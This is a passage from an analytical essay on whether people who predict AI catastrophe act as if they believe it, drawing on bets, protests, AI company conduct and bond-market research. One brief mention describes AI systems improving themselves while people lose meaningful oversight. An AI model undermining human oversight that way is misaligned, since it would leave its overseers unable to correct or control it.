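Most worried people do much less. About a hundred people protested in the rain outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, according to AFP's *'We don't want to die'* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested some demonstrators. Pho's later article, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), describes a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures.

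That gap would be stronger evidence of insincerity if drastic measures clearly worked. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, but thinks Anthropic would ignore one more protester, has no reason to join a protest. Some people who share Callender's fears think hunger strikes mostly reach those who already agree, and prefer to do research or lobby politicians. A believer who thinks nothing will help may spend more time with their children instead.

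### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

People can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, who finds Yudkowsky's fears fanciful, gave him $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

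If Yudkowsky could only protect the $100 from inflation, he would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 above 50% to expect a gain. If he could invest it at 2% above inflation, it would grow to about $129 in 13 years, and a chance above about 35% would be enough.

The bet is also a loan at about 5.5% annual interest above inflation, since $100 doubles in 13 years. A person with credit card debt might accept that rate even if they were certain the world would survive. The stake was also small, and Yudkowsky wrote in the terms that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about dates. He was partly joking about exploiting Caplan's perfect betting record by having him bet on humanity's survival. So the bet is much weaker evidence of what Yudkowsky expects than its fame suggests.

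In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan remarks that although Yudkowsky has "legions of disciples", only one other person had accepted these terms. Greg Colbourn took $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. He also made a more serious bet of €10,000 that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. Most of the others had a good reason to refuse Caplan's terms. Someone who gives AI an 80% chance of killing everyone this century, but only a 10% chance of doing it before 2030, would expect to lose money on them.

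Bets about economic growth avoid the problem of collecting the winnings. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They should expect a profit if they think the chance is above 20%. The stakes are large enough to suggest that both sides are sincere, but the bet is about the speed of change, and growth that fast could come before a catastrophe or without one.

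### Company leaders who keep building

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25%. All three companies have continued to build more powerful systems.

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen told readers to watch the actions of people who expect AI catastrophe rather than their words, and suggested that they talk up the danger to make their work seem important. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out that both companies issued warnings, released bigger models and filed to go public. In 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that AI was approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems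 and people lose meaningful oversight. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own products and tools.

The leaders usually answer that somebody less careful would build the technology if they stopped. Some evidence supports this. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports.

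The answer can be sincere and still be wrong. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if her company stays out. If she joins, she has a one-in-three chance of building the dangerous system first, in which case she thinks her caution would cut the risk to 20%. Joining then lowers the overall risk from 30% to about 27%. But if one more competitor makes everyone hurry, and that adds five percentage points, joining raises the risk to about 32%. People who fear AI equally could therefore choose opposite careers because they disagree about how rivals will react. The founder also stands to make a lot of money by joining, which is a reason to check her estimate carefully.

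If competition is the real reason, leaders should support binding rules that also cover their rivals, and slow down when competition allows. Amodei has called for binding regulation, but asking for a law takes much less sacrifice than obeying one or delaying a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. OpenAI's delay shows that it will give up some revenue for safety, but not whether its leaders expect extinction, since any company might delay a product that could help hackers.

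Employees' private statements are a better test of Andreessen's explanation. If the warnings were a sales technique, the people closest to the models should be less worried than the public statements suggest. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources in November 2026. They said many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

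Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so these interviews can't show how common the fear is. But they are hard to explain as marketing. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a man named Marks saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Andreessen's explanation also predicts the opposite. Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. So at least some of the fear inside the companies is probably real, and the people who feel it keep working there.

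### What interest rates reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that investors' decisions about how much to save for the distant future should reveal whether they expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to lend if they expect to die before they can spend their savings, or if they expect to be far richer later and so would rather spend more now. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

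A simplified version of the standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + annual chance of extinction + expected growth

where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and impatience is how much people prefer spending sooner. With 1% for impatience, no risk of extinction and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. Adding a 5% annual risk of extinction raises it to 8%, and expecting 15% growth instead of 2% raises it to 16%. Chow and colleagues found that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong.

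The test is much better at detecting near-certainty of catastrophe than moderate worry. If lenders think there is a 20% chance that nobody will be alive in 30 years, they need 1.25 times as much money back (1/0.8), which adds only about 0.75 percentage points to the annual rate. If they think the chance is 90%, they need ten times as much back, which adds about 8 points. Low rates therefore show that investors as a group don't expect almost certain extinction, but they don't rule out a risk that would make a person save 44% of her income instead of 50%.

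Later research has made the results harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the annual returns buyers would earn, fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the simple formula, yields should have risen if progress had made investors expect a boom or extinction.

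Andrews and Farboodi list several possible explanations. Investors may have come to expect slower growth in spending, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. AI may be enriching people who save most of their gains and so buy more bonds. Or investors may think that growth will make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against a default didn't change as it would if that were the reason. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren extended the method and found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. These studies are good evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but nobody can yet say which belief about AI is responsible.

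AI news doesn't explain the rise in real rates since 2020, so the rise doesn't count as a delayed success for the test. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) puts the rise in the underlying US rate at about one percentage point, but its estimates of that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the days around AI releases.

Economists also dispute the theory. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms, and if it mostly brings wonderful new products, people may want to save up for them. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from companies' spending on AI that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point,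 because people who face so much risk want safe savings.

Interest rates can show that most investors don't share the strongest version of the fear of AI. They can't test whether the people who fear AI are sincere, because there are too few of them to move the bond market. Someone who holds the strongest version could act on it by taking out a long fixed-rate loan, provided they can keep up the payments if they turn out to be wrong.

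### Why sincere believers don't turn to violence

A person can really expect AI to kill everyone and still not attack the people building it, though some critics say otherwise. Expecting a disaster doesn't make it right to hurt people, and most of those who fear AI think, like most people, that killing and arson are wrong. Plenty of people likewise believe that cigarettes kill millions every year, and they don't bomb tobacco factories.

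Violence would also fail, because several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, and an attack on one would leave the others working. An attack would make the public less willing to listen to the attackers' cause, and governments less willing to agree to the treaty many believers want. According to UnHerd (2026), Stop AI, the group Reichstadter belonged to, favours civil disobedience and argues on its website that non-violent movements can succeed quickly when enough people take part. Sincere and insincere believers both have good reasons to remain peaceful, so their peacefulness is not evidence of insincerity.

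### Conduct that separates belief from belief in belief

If someone says they expect AI to kill them before they retire, stopping saving for retirement is much stronger evidence that they mean it than continuing to save is evidence that they don't. Suppose that 30% of people who sincerely expect this stop saving, and that 5% of people who only profess to expect it do. An observer who initially thinks a person is equally likely to be in either group should become about 86% sure that the person is sincere if they stop saving, but should drop only to about 42% if they continue. Critics who cite believers' pensions as a sign of insincerity are therefore relying on the weaker evidence.

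The best evidence that someone holds this belief is a choice that requires a sacrifice, that they would have no reason to make without the belief, and that wins them no approval. Turning down a well-paid job at an AI company and never mentioning it meets all three conditions. Announcing the same decision to a room of AI safety researchers is weaker evidence, because the researchers may reward the person for it. Signing an open letter is very weak evidence, because it requires almost no sacrifice and pleases the signer's friends.

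If a woman's stated chance of catastrophe by 2035 rises from 10% to 60%, at least one of her plans for the years after 2035 should probably change too. She might take a long trip now instead of at retirement, or decide against a ten-year training course. If her estimate rises and falls with the news but her plans never change, she may be using it to show how worried she is.

She can check this herself by writing down, before the next piece of news, one decision she would make differently if she put the chance of catastrophe at 60% rather than 10%. There may be few such decisions, and she may have good reasons for leaving most of her life alone. But if she has a reason ready for leaving every decision she considers unchanged, she is behaving like the owner of the dragon, who has an excuse ready for every test.
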